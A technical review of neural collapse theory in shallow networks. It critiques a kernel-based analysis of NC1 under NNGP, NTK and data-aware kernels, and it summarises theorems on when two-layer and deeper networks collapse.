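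For erf units, Kothapalli and Tirer expand the kernels for classes far from zero and conclude that the NTK and NNGP kernels have similar NC1. This expansion is unreliable because it makes the erf kernel positive between classes on opposite sides of zero, where it is actually negative. For classes that mirror each other, the expansion's leading term for the between-class variance then cancels to zero, which would make NC1 infinite.

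The kernels are easy to evaluate without the expansion. The table uses two classes with means of ±2 in every coordinate and variance 0.25, and a network with hidden weights of variance 1/d and no biases.

| Features | NC1 at d = 1 | NC1 at very large d |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Erf, NNGP kernel | 0.009 | 0.107 |
| Erf, NTK | 0.032 | 0.214 |
| ReLU, NNGP kernel | 0.125 | 0.116 |
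| ReLU, NTK | 0.125 | 0.230 |

The NTK is never more collapsed than the NNGP kernel. Its NC1 is about twice as large at large d and more than three times as large for erf at d = 1, where "close" overstates the similarity. The extra variation comes from the NTK's second part, whose features are the input multiplied by the slope of each unit. Both the input and the slope vary within a class, and for ReLU at large d this part alone has an NC1 of 0.34.

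There is also a more direct reason not to look for collapse in lazy training. Neural collapse concerns the hidden activations, and in the lazy limit their kernel is still the NNGP kernel after training. The NTK's features are gradients, so its NC1 measures variability in the gradients rather than in the activations.

*Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) derives collapse from the NTK of a finite network. It assumes that this kernel develops a block structure during training, with inputs from the same class more strongly correlated than inputs from different classes. The fixed kernel of an infinitely wide lazy network cannot develop this structure. Kothapalli and Tirer object that the assumption does not explain how a network would develop the block structure.

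### Two Gaussian classes in 1 to 128 dimensions

The main experiment uses the same two classes as the table. Every coordinate of an input has mean −2 in one class and +2 in the other, with variance 0.25. Kothapalli and Tirer vary n from 128 to 1,024 and d from 1 to 128, and draw ten datasets for each combination. They compute NC1 for the two infinite-width kernels and for a trained network with 500 hidden units.

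For erf, NC1 rises with d for both the NNGP kernel and the NTK. At d = 1, the measured NC1 of the NNGP kernel is about 0.008, close to the calculated 0.009. For ReLU, NC1 stays almost constant for the NNGP kernel and rises for the NTK. The values in the table follow the same pattern in all four cases.

For erf, NC1 rises with the input dimension d because the features suppress less of the noise in higher dimensions. In one dimension, noise can change only how far an input lies from zero, and erf flattens out for large inputs, so most of that variation disappears in the features. In many dimensions, almost all the noise is perpendicular to the line joining the class means. This noise changes the input's direction, and therefore the mix of units that respond, which flattening does little to remove. One of the d noise directions lies along the line and d − 1 are perpendicular to it, so NC1 is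 roughly the average of the table's two columns with weights 1/d and (d − 1)/d. This average is about 0.06 at d = 2 and 0.095 at d = 8, so most of the rise is over by d = 8.

ReLU does not flatten out, so its NNGP kernel gets no extra collapse at d = 1 and loses little as d grows. Kothapalli and Tirer find lower NC1 for erf than for ReLU at every d, both in the kernels and in trained networks. The calculation also gives lower NC1 for erf with the NNGP kernel, but the advantage shrinks from a factor of 14 at d = 1 to less than 10% at large d. An activation that produces strong collapse on one-dimensional data may therefore have little advantage on images.

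The trained network departs from this pattern above d = 32, where its trend in NC1 shifts. Kothapalli and Tirer attribute the shift to finite width, but when they report it they do not say whether NC1 rises or falls relative to the kernels. The only indication comes later, when they write that a reduction in the data-aware kernel's NC1 "aligns with" the behaviour of the trained network. This suggests that the trained network's features are more collapsed than the infinite-width kernels predict.

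*Kernel vs. Kernel*, the 2024 preprint of the same paper, treats a larger d as more complex data and uses the result to explain why Papyan and colleagues found less collapse on ImageNet than on MNIST. The experiment supports this explanation poorly, because the classes become easier to separate as d grows. They lie 4√d standard deviations from the plane halfway between them, which is 4 at d = 1 and 45 at d = 128. The NC1 of the raw inputs is 1/16 at every d, and the kernel's NC1 rises because erf responds differently to noise in different directions. ImageNet also differs from MNIST in many ways besides input dimension, including the number of classes and the difficulty of telling them apart.

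### The data-aware kernel at widths 2,000 and 500

Kothapalli and Tirer also solve the equations for Seroussi and colleagues' data-aware kernel on the same datasets, with 2,000 and 500 units. At 2,000 units, NC1 is close to its value for the infinite-width kernels. At 500 units, it is noticeably lower when d is at least 8 and n is at least 512.

This fits the equations, in which the correction to the NNGP kernel grows with n and shrinks with m. On these datasets, the correction mainly increases the variance of the hidden weights along the line joining the class means, which strengthens the features' response to the class but not to the noise. At large d, doubling this variance lowers NC1 from 0.107 to 0.067, and quadrupling it lowers NC1 to 0.044.

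The kernel also adapts to pure noise. Kothapalli and Tirer solved the equations for 1,024 examples in 32 dimensions, once for the two classes above and once with both classes drawn from the same distribution. In both cases, the hidden weights started with equal variance in every direction and ended with unequal variances. Montanari and Wang's networks did something similar when they fitted accidental patterns in a finite sample. A difference between the data-aware kernel and the NNGP kernel is therefore not evidence of useful features, and a low NC1 on the training set could partly reflect memorised noise.

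The equations and the trained network differ in both initial scale and training. The equations use s_a² = 1/128, the value that Kothapalli and Tirer take from Seroussi and colleagues, which corresponds to output weights with a starting variance of 1/(128m). The trained network's output weights start with variance 1/m, so its outputs begin about eleven times larger and its training should be lazier. The equations also describe the long-run average of noisy training with weight decay, while the network was trained for 1,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of one millionth. Agreement between the two would be encouraging, but a disagreement could have causes other than an error in the theory.

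### High-variance classes that barely overlap

A second dataset keeps the means at ±2 but raises the variance from 0.25 to 4. Kothapalli and Tirer present it as a more realistic case, where the two classes overlap significantly and a linear rule cannot separate them. The data-aware kernel approximates the trained network reasonably well at d = 8, 16 and 32, but at d = 64 and 128 the network's NC1 is almost twice the kernel's prediction.

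The classes overlap in any single coordinate, where the means are one standard deviation from the midpoint, but a classifier can use all the coordinates together. Along the line joining the means, each class centre is 2√d from the midpoint and the standard deviation is 2, so the centres lie √d standard deviations from the separating plane. The best linear rule misclassifies about 16% of inputs at d = 1 (not included in this experiment), 0.2% at d = 8, 0.003% at d = 16, and less than one in a trillion at d = 64. The plane is also easy to find, because the average of y_j x_j over 128 examples lies within about 5 degrees of the line joining the means.

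The kernel's prediction therefore fails on the datasets that are easiest to separate, so overlap cannot be the reason. This dataset differs in the amount of noise in its features. Its raw NC1 is 4/4 = 1 instead of 1/16, and at large d the erf NNGP kernel has an NC1 of about 1.5.

That last number suggests a possible explanation, which the paper does not test. A network that trains lazily roughly keeps its starting features, so its NC1 would stay near 1.5. If the data-aware kernel predicts a large reduction at d = 64 and 128, such a network would look much less collapsed than the theory predicts. The prediction would then fail because the weights moved too little, not because the kernel handles noisy data poorly.

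### Classes of unequal size

Kothapalli and Tirer also split 2,048 examples unevenly between the two low-variance classes, using splits of 768/1,280, 512/1,536 and 256/1,792. As the split becomes more uneven, the NC1 of the trained network and that of the kernels move in opposite directions. They found the same with four classes and 1,024 examples. The 2024 preprint had described the results for the same splits of 2,048 more favourably, as good approximations for the first two and a slight overestimate for the third.

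They suggest that the smaller class has too few samples for the data-aware kernel. That may be true, but it does not explain why the NNGP kernel and the NTK follow the same trend, since both are fixed functions that need no samples.

Part of the disagreement may come from the NC1 formula. Its derivation splits the total variance into within-class and between-class parts, but averages some terms over examples and others over classes. These averages agree only if the classes have the same size. If the two classes have mean features h and −h, as they do for erf on mirror-image classes, and their shares of the data differ by δ, then the overall mean feature has length δ‖h‖.

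- By the definition of NC1, the between-class variance is the average squared distance of the two class means from the overall mean, which is (1 + δ²)‖h‖².
- By the kernel formula, it is the squared length of the class means minus the squared length of the overall mean, which is (1 − δ²)‖h‖².

The definition and the kernel formula give the same within-class variance, but as the imbalance grows, NC1 falls under the definition and rises under the kernel formula, even when the features are identical.

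| Split of 2,048 examples | δ | NC1 by the definition | NC1 by the kernel formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 768 and 1,280 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 512 and 1,536 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 256 and 1,792 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 2.29 |

The values are relative to the balanced case. If Kothapalli and Tirer computed the network's NC1 from its features using the definition, but the kernels' NC1 using their formula, the opposing trends would appear even if the network and the kernels did not differ. The two methods differ by a factor of 3.6 at the most uneven split. This explanation depends on how they computed the network's value, and the real features could add trends of their own. Recomputing both values with the same formula would show how much of the effect remains. The results for balanced classes are unaffected.

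### Collapse relative to the raw data

NC1 can be low even if a network has learned nothing, because the inputs may already be tightly clustered. As the variance within each input class goes to zero, NC1 goes to zero for any reasonable features, including random ones. Kothapalli and Tirer therefore propose a relative measure, the NC1 of the features divided by the NC1 of the raw inputs. A value below 1 means that the features are more collapsed than the data.

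For ReLU in one dimension, with balanced mirror-image classes, they derive a relative NC1 of 2, meaning that the random ReLU features are half as collapsed as the inputs. This value matches the appendix's formula (0.125/0.0625) but not the main text's, which would give 1.

They then test erf kernels on classes with means of ±10 and variance 1. The raw data has an NC1 of 0.01, so relative NC1 is 100 times ordinary NC1. In high dimensions, relative NC1 exceeds 1 for both infinite-width kernels. The NNGP formula gives an ordinary NC1 of about 0.05 at large d, five times that of the raw data.

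The same division changes how to interpret the main experiment. The erf NNGP kernel's ratio to the raw data rises from about 0.14 at d = 1 to 1.7 at large d, so the untrained features go from much more collapsed than the inputs to less collapsed. The inputs in these datasets are already nearly ideal, and a hidden layer with random weights can only make them less collapsed once the noise has many directions. A trained network then has to learn features just to match the collapse of the raw data. According to the large-d calculation, the data-aware kernel would need to roughly double the weight variance along the line between the classes to do so.

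### Width, step size and dimension in the same sweep

Kothapalli and Tirer solved the data-aware kernel's equations at two widths but trained the two-layer network at only one. Without a wider trained network for comparison, the shift above d = 32 could have several causes. Finite width is a reasonable guess because the kernel's NC1 falls when the width drops from 2,000 to 500 units, but that result comes from solving the equations, not from training networks.

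Raising d at a fixed width also changes how far the hidden weights move relative to their initial size. The network has no output scaling factor, and its output weights start at about 1/√500, or 0.045. The gradient of each hidden weight is proportional to the corresponding small output weight, so the network fits the labels mainly by changing its output weights. The initial hidden weights shrink as 1/√d, while the inputs' contribution to the gradient along the line between the classes grows as √d, so relative movement in that direction grows in proportion to d. A rough estimate for the low-variance data gives a movement of about 0.01% at d = 1 and 1% at d = 128 by the time the network fits the labels.

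The direction of this effect fits a departure that appears only at high d, but the effect is too large. A 1% movement should leave NC1 close to its value for the random starting features. Either the shift comes from something else, such as random differences between a 500-unit network and the infinite-width average, or the network moved more than the stated settings imply. Measuring NC1 before and after training would distinguish the two.

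The learning rate is a further complication on the high-variance data, where Kothapalli and Tirer raised it from 0.001 to 0.005 and doubled the number of steps to make the network converge. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that training stops being lazy when the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss exceeds 2. Here the largest curvature lies along the labels, and at initialization it is about

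2(0.312m + 0.340d),

where the first term comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights. With m = 500, the product with the learning rate is 1.59 at d = 8, 1.78 at d = 64 and 1.99 at d = 128. The two dimensions where the network misses the prediction are thus the two closest to the threshold, and at d = 128 the differences between random starts of a 500-unit network are enough to put some runs above it. On the low-variance data, with the smaller rate, the product never exceeds 0.9.

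The calculation does not show that large steps caused the discrepancy, and an early catapult could raise or lower NC1. But the experiment increased d and the effective step size together. A cleaner sweep would lower the learning rate as d grows to keep the product of learning rate and curvature constant. It would also test each dimension at several widths with α√m fixed, as Geiger and colleagues did.

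## Theorems on when shallow networks collapse

Kothapalli and Tirer measured how much two-layer networks collapse, but a measured NC1 does not show how much collapse the data allowed. Hong and Ling show that whether a two-layer ReLU network can collapse completely depends on the input dimension, the number of samples per class and the noise in the data, but not on the width.

### Collapse as a set of linear conditions

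The network has no biases and one output for each of C equally large classes. The loss adds two penalties to the training error, one on the squared output weights and one on the squared hidden activations of the training examples. The activation penalty replaces weight decay on the hidden weights because it is easier to analyse.

The argument has three steps.

1. Ignore the inputs and let the features be any nonnegative numbers. Replacing each example's features with its class average cannot raise the training error, because the loss is convex, and it lowers the activation penalty unless the features were already equal. At the lowest loss, NC1 is therefore zero.
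2. Hong and Ling prove that the class means at this minimum are also perpendicular and equally long. Nonnegative vectors are perpendicular only if they have no positive component in common, so each hidden unit is active for at most one class.
3. A real network reaches this minimum if its hidden weights can produce such features. For each class, there must be a weight vector w with w·x = 1 for every training input in the class and w·x ≤ 0 for every training input outside it.

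One unit per class is enough, and any further units can be copies. The conditions for collapse are therefore the same for a network with a billion units as for one with C units.

The equations for one class require all n/C of its training inputs to lie on the hyperplane w·x = 1. A hyperplane in d dimensions can pass through d points in general position, but an additional point will almost surely not lie on it. Complete collapse is therefore impossible for data with continuous noise if d is smaller than n/C. If d is at least n and the inputs are linearly independent, w·x can be chosen freely for every training input, so the conditions always have a solution.

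Complete collapse also requires that a plane can separate each class from the others. Suppose one class contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A wide ReLU network can fit these labels, but w·x takes opposite values at the two points of each class, so it cannot equal 1 at both.

### Gaussian classes between the two bounds

Between n/C and n, the answer depends on the noise. For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, one can build a suitable w directly.

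1. Choose w perpendicular to the noise vectors of all n/2 examples in the first class. Then w·x is the same for all of them.
2. This leaves d − n/2 directions for w. The part of μ in those directions has length of about ‖μ‖√((d − n/2)/d), and w should point along it.
3. The largest of the n/2 noise values in the other class is about σ√(2 log(n/2)). It has to be smaller than the length in step 2.

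Collapse is therefore possible if σ/‖μ‖ is below a constant times √((d − n/2)/(d log(n/2))), which is the condition Hong and Ling prove. With 300 samples per class, the estimated limit on σ/‖μ‖ is about 0.09 at d = 330 and 0.17 at d = 450.

Above a higher threshold for d, the noise no longer matters. The n/C equations leave d − n/C free directions. Random inequalities usually have a common solution when there are fewer than two per free direction, so the inequalities from the other classes need about (C − 1)n/(2C) free directions. In total, d must be about (C + 1)n/(2C), which is 0.75n for two classes and 0.55n for ten. Hong and Ling's theorem gives this threshold, with corrections that shrink as n grows. They also solved the linear conditions numerically for two classes of 300 samples. At high noise, the conditions became solvable when d reached about 0.75n, as predicted.

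These results show that a collapsed minimum exists, but they don't show that training finds it. Hong and Ling trained two-layer ReLU networks on two Gaussian classes with stochastic gradient descent for 100,000 epochs, with ‖μ‖ = 1 and d between 1.1 and 4 times the number of samples per class. At σ = 0.18, NC1 fell as d grew and was below 10^(−4) for every d except the smallest. At σ of 0.8 or more, NC1 was about the same for every d, even though the theorem guarantees a collapsed minimum once d reaches twice the number of samples per class. Hong and Ling suggest that noisy data make the gradients less consistent from step to step, so training either converges very slowly or gets stuck.

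### The conditions on Kothapalli and Tirer's grid

Hong and Ling did not study Kothapalli and Tirer's two-class grid, so applying their conditions to it is an inference.

| Samples n | Samples per class | d = 1, 2, 8 or 32 | d = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64 | impossible | possible |
| 256 | 128 | impossible | depends on the data |
| 512 | 256 | impossible | impossible |
| 1,024 | 512 | impossible | impossible |

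Only one of the 20 settings, n = d = 128, is certain to have a collapsed minimum. At n = 256 and d = 128 there are as many equations as unknowns, so each class determines a single w. That w points in a nearly random direction, and a rough calculation for the low-variance data gives about a one in four chance that the inequalities also hold for both classes.

The cases where collapse is impossible follow from geometry alone, so they hold for any bias-free two-layer ReLU network, however it is trained. The guarantee of collapse also requires the activation penalty, which does not depend on the length of the hidden weight vectors. Kothapalli and Tirer used weight decay, which penalises long weight vectors, so the minimum of their loss need not be collapsed even at n = d = 128.

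Complete collapse is harder with the paper's other activation, erf. Erf has no flat region where a unit's output could stay constant while w·x varies, so w·x must be constant within each of the two classes. The vector w must then be perpendicular to n − 2 independent differences between examples, which requires d to be at least n − 1. This also rules out complete collapse at n = 256 and d = 128.

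Complete collapse was therefore impossible at almost every point on the grid, and the measured NC1 values reflect partial collapse. The conditions also do not explain why behaviour would change at d = 32 for every n, because the thresholds are proportional to n.

### Collapse without good predictions

When d is at least n, the conditions have a solution for any labels. A network can then collapse completely on random labels, even though no classifier can predict new random labels better than chance. This agrees with the experiments of Göring and colleagues, in which measures of feature learning looked much the same for true and shuffled labels.

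Hong and Ling also study the test error with real labels, for a classifier with one collapsed unit for each of two Gaussian classes. If the noise satisfies the condition for opposite means, some collapsed classifier has a test error of at most a constant divided by n². But if d is at least n log(n/2) and the noise is high, every collapsed classifier has a large test error.

The second result is weaker evidence against collapse than it seems, because very noisy classes are hard for any method. With σ = 2‖μ‖, even the best possible classifier gets 30.9% of new inputs wrong. For 100 samples per class and d = 1,000, Hong and Ling's lower bound is about 31.7%, before a sampling correction that would lower it. Both results concern the best collapsed classifier, which someone who knew μ could pick out. Training uses only the noisy examples, so it may find a much worse one.

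### What an extra layer changes

Width starts to matter when there is another hidden layer. In Hong and Ling's three-layer network, a first layer of fixed random ReLU units feeds a second hidden layer, whose features should collapse. The width of the first layer is therefore the input dimension of the second. Once the first layer's outputs are linearly independent across the n training examples, a collapsed minimum exists for any labels, by the earlier argument. This requires only that the inputs have length 1, that no two are parallel, and that the first layer is wide enough.

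Hong and Ling summarise the required width as about n log n, but their bound also contains the fourth power of the data matrix's largest singular value. For n inputs spread evenly over d dimensions, with n larger than d, that factor is about (n/d)², or 10,000 when n = 1,000 and d = 10. In their experiment on 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images, collapse became stronger as the first layer widened to 20,000 units, but the class means still differed from the ideal arrangement by about one part in a thousand.

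Two other papers prove collapse for networks that end in linear layers. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a wide first layer and at least two final linear layers. It proves that gradient descent with weight decay reaches a low training error with balanced linear layers, meaning that neighbouring weight matrices have matching sizes in every direction. It also proves that these two properties make the features collapse within each class.

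Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, remove the need for balance. Their model starts with an infinitely wide two-layer network with mean-field scaling, whose output h(x) is a vector of p numbers. A linear layer with weight matrix V then gives the predictions Vᵀh(x), one per class, with p at least C. The vectors h(x) are the features that should collapse, and the loss includes weight decay and a small amount of noise.

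Their central result concerns any point where the training loss and the gradient are both small.

1. When the gradient is zero, weight decay on each unit's output weights a_i exactly balances the pull of the training errors. Each error reaches a_i through V, so a_i is a combination of V's columns, apart from a noise term that averages out over the units.
2. Since h(x) is a weighted average of the a_i, it is also a combination of V's columns.
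3. When the loss is small, Vᵀh(x) is close to the label. If V's columns are linearly independent, only one combination of them gives exactly that label, so all examples of a class have nearly the same h(x).

The argument needs no condition on d because h(x) does not have to be the output of a single layer of ReLU units. Weight decay is essential because it removes any part of h(x) that does not affect the predictions.

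Wu and Mondelli bound the remaining variation by the loss and the size of the gradient. The bound includes the squared gradient norm divided by the fourth power of the weight-decay strength, so at a strength of 10^(−4) it is useful only if the gradient norm is far below 10^(−8). Their experiments suggest that collapse occurs under much weaker conditions. On MNIST digits regrouped into three classes, with 6,272 units in the first layer and p = 16, NC1 fell together with the loss and the gradient and settled at a low value. The linear layers stayed clearly unbalanced, a case that the theory of Jacot and colleagues does not cover.

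They also prove that training reaches such points. If the network's output is multiplied by a large enough constant, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) brings the loss down to a value proportional to the regularisation strength. The proof relies on the hidden-feature kernel at initialisation. The weights stay close to their starting distribution while the loss falls, which resembles lazy training, and collapse follows later as weight decay acts. Weak enough regularisation and long enough training keep NC1 below any target value, except during periods of finite total length.

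When a plane separates the data with a fixed margin, a two-stage version of the training also gives a test error that falls roughly as log n/√n. Collapse and good prediction occur together in this case, but the test-error bound comes from the margin, not the collapse.

### Gradient flow on a two-layer network

The results on linear final layers do not apply to ordinary two-layer networks. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyses training in this case, with logistic or cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. The data are orthogonally separable, meaning that x·x′ is positive for any two inputs of the same class and negative for inputs of different classes. The weights start very small, and the two layers are balanced.

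1. Early in training the weights stay small, but the hidden weight vectors rotate. Each one either turns towards the average input of one class or stops responding to all the training inputs. From then on, each active unit responds to a single class, so the features of different classes are perpendicular.
2. Later, the units of each class behave like a separate linear network trained on that class alone. Their weights grow without limit, and their directions converge to a single direction u, which maximises the smallest value of u·x over the class.

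The features of a class therefore end up on a ray, with lengths proportional to u·x. They meet at a point only if u·x is the same for every example, which is the equation in Hong and Ling's conditions.

The ray explains how much a two-layer ReLU network can gain from feature learning on the low-variance grid, where the data are almost always orthogonally separable. If the hidden weights point along the line joining the class means, NC1 is 1/(8d), which is 0.125 at d = 1, 0.004 at d = 32 and 0.001 at d = 128. Random ReLU features give about 0.12 at every d. In one dimension, training cannot change NC1, because each unit only multiplies the distance from zero by a constant on one side. In 128 dimensions, learning this direction could lower NC1 about a hundredfold, even where complete collapse is impossible.

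The theorem requires only one well-placed unit per class, so feature learning here comes from the small starting weights, not the width. For more than two classes, Min and colleagues need stronger assumptions, namely that the classes are more clearly separated and that every unit starts out roughly aligned with one class.

In a test on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, three directions captured the trained network's features with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with 61% for the raw images. The paper also predicted that rescaling the features to a fixed length would turn the ray into a point. Adding such a normalisation layer to a modified ResNet-18 did strengthen collapse within classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

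### Depth divided by width

In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a typical network collapses when its weights are sampled from the Bayesian posterior. Their networks have L hidden layers of m linear units and one output per class. Results based on gradient flow or the minimum of the loss instead describe the end of very long training.

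They assume that the kernel of the inputs has only three distinct values, one for an input paired with itself, one for two inputs of the same class and one for inputs of different classes. The kernel of every layer then has a within-class and a between-class strength, and NC1 is proportional to their ratio. One set of equations carries these strengths forward from the inputs, and another carries information about the labels back from the output. Within each layer, both equations use the same factor, so the product of the two quantities stays constant and the factor is the same in every layer. With little label noise, each layer multiplies NC1 by

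1 − r/(m + r − C).

Here r is the number of samples per class divided by the between-class strength in the last layer. Each layer therefore lowers NC1 by a fraction of about r/m, and L layers lower it by a factor of about e^(−rL/m). When m and L are both large, the total depends on them only through L/m. The number r itself follows from

r_0 = r(1 + (r − C)/m)^L,

where r_0 is its value for an untrained network. In one of their examples with five classes, r_0 is about 1.4 and NC1 falls to roughly 53% of its input value at L/m = 0.25. That takes 16 layers of 64 units or 128 layers of 512 units.

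With a single hidden layer, the effect is tiny unless r is comparable to m. The output scale controls r, because a smaller prior variance of the output weights makes r_0 larger. On Kothapalli and Tirer's low-variance data, r_0 is about 0.125/s_a², where s_a²/m is the prior variance of each output weight. The table shows how much one hidden layer lowers NC1 relative to the raw inputs.

| Output scale s_a² | Reduction in NC1, m = 500 | Reduction in NC1, m = 5,000 |
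|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard scaling) | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
| 1/128 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 1/m (mean-field scaling) | 10% | 10% |

As in the counting argument, the effect persists as width grows only with mean-field scaling. Even then the reduction is only 10%, whereas Hong and Ling's conditions allow a ReLU network to collapse completely when d is at least n. The two results are compatible because Hong and Ling describe the best weights under a penalty on activations, while the posterior describes typical weights that fit the labels, most of which leave the features spread out.

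The law is only a rough guide to the two-layer experiments. Erf and ReLU units can collapse in ways that linear units cannot, and real samples do not have exactly three kernel values. The equations are most reliable when Ln/m is small, but n/m ranges from 0.26 to 2 on Kothapalli and Tirer's grid at 500 units.

Gawade and colleagues tested the law on linear networks with 16 layers of 256 units, trained on 40 examples from four Gaussian classes. NC1 fell more slowly than predicted in the first few layers, then fell by the predicted factor. For an erf network with three hidden layers, they solved approximate equations for classes arranged in an XOR pattern. The predictions matched the trained networks best in the first hidden layer, and the deeper layers collapsed more than predicted.
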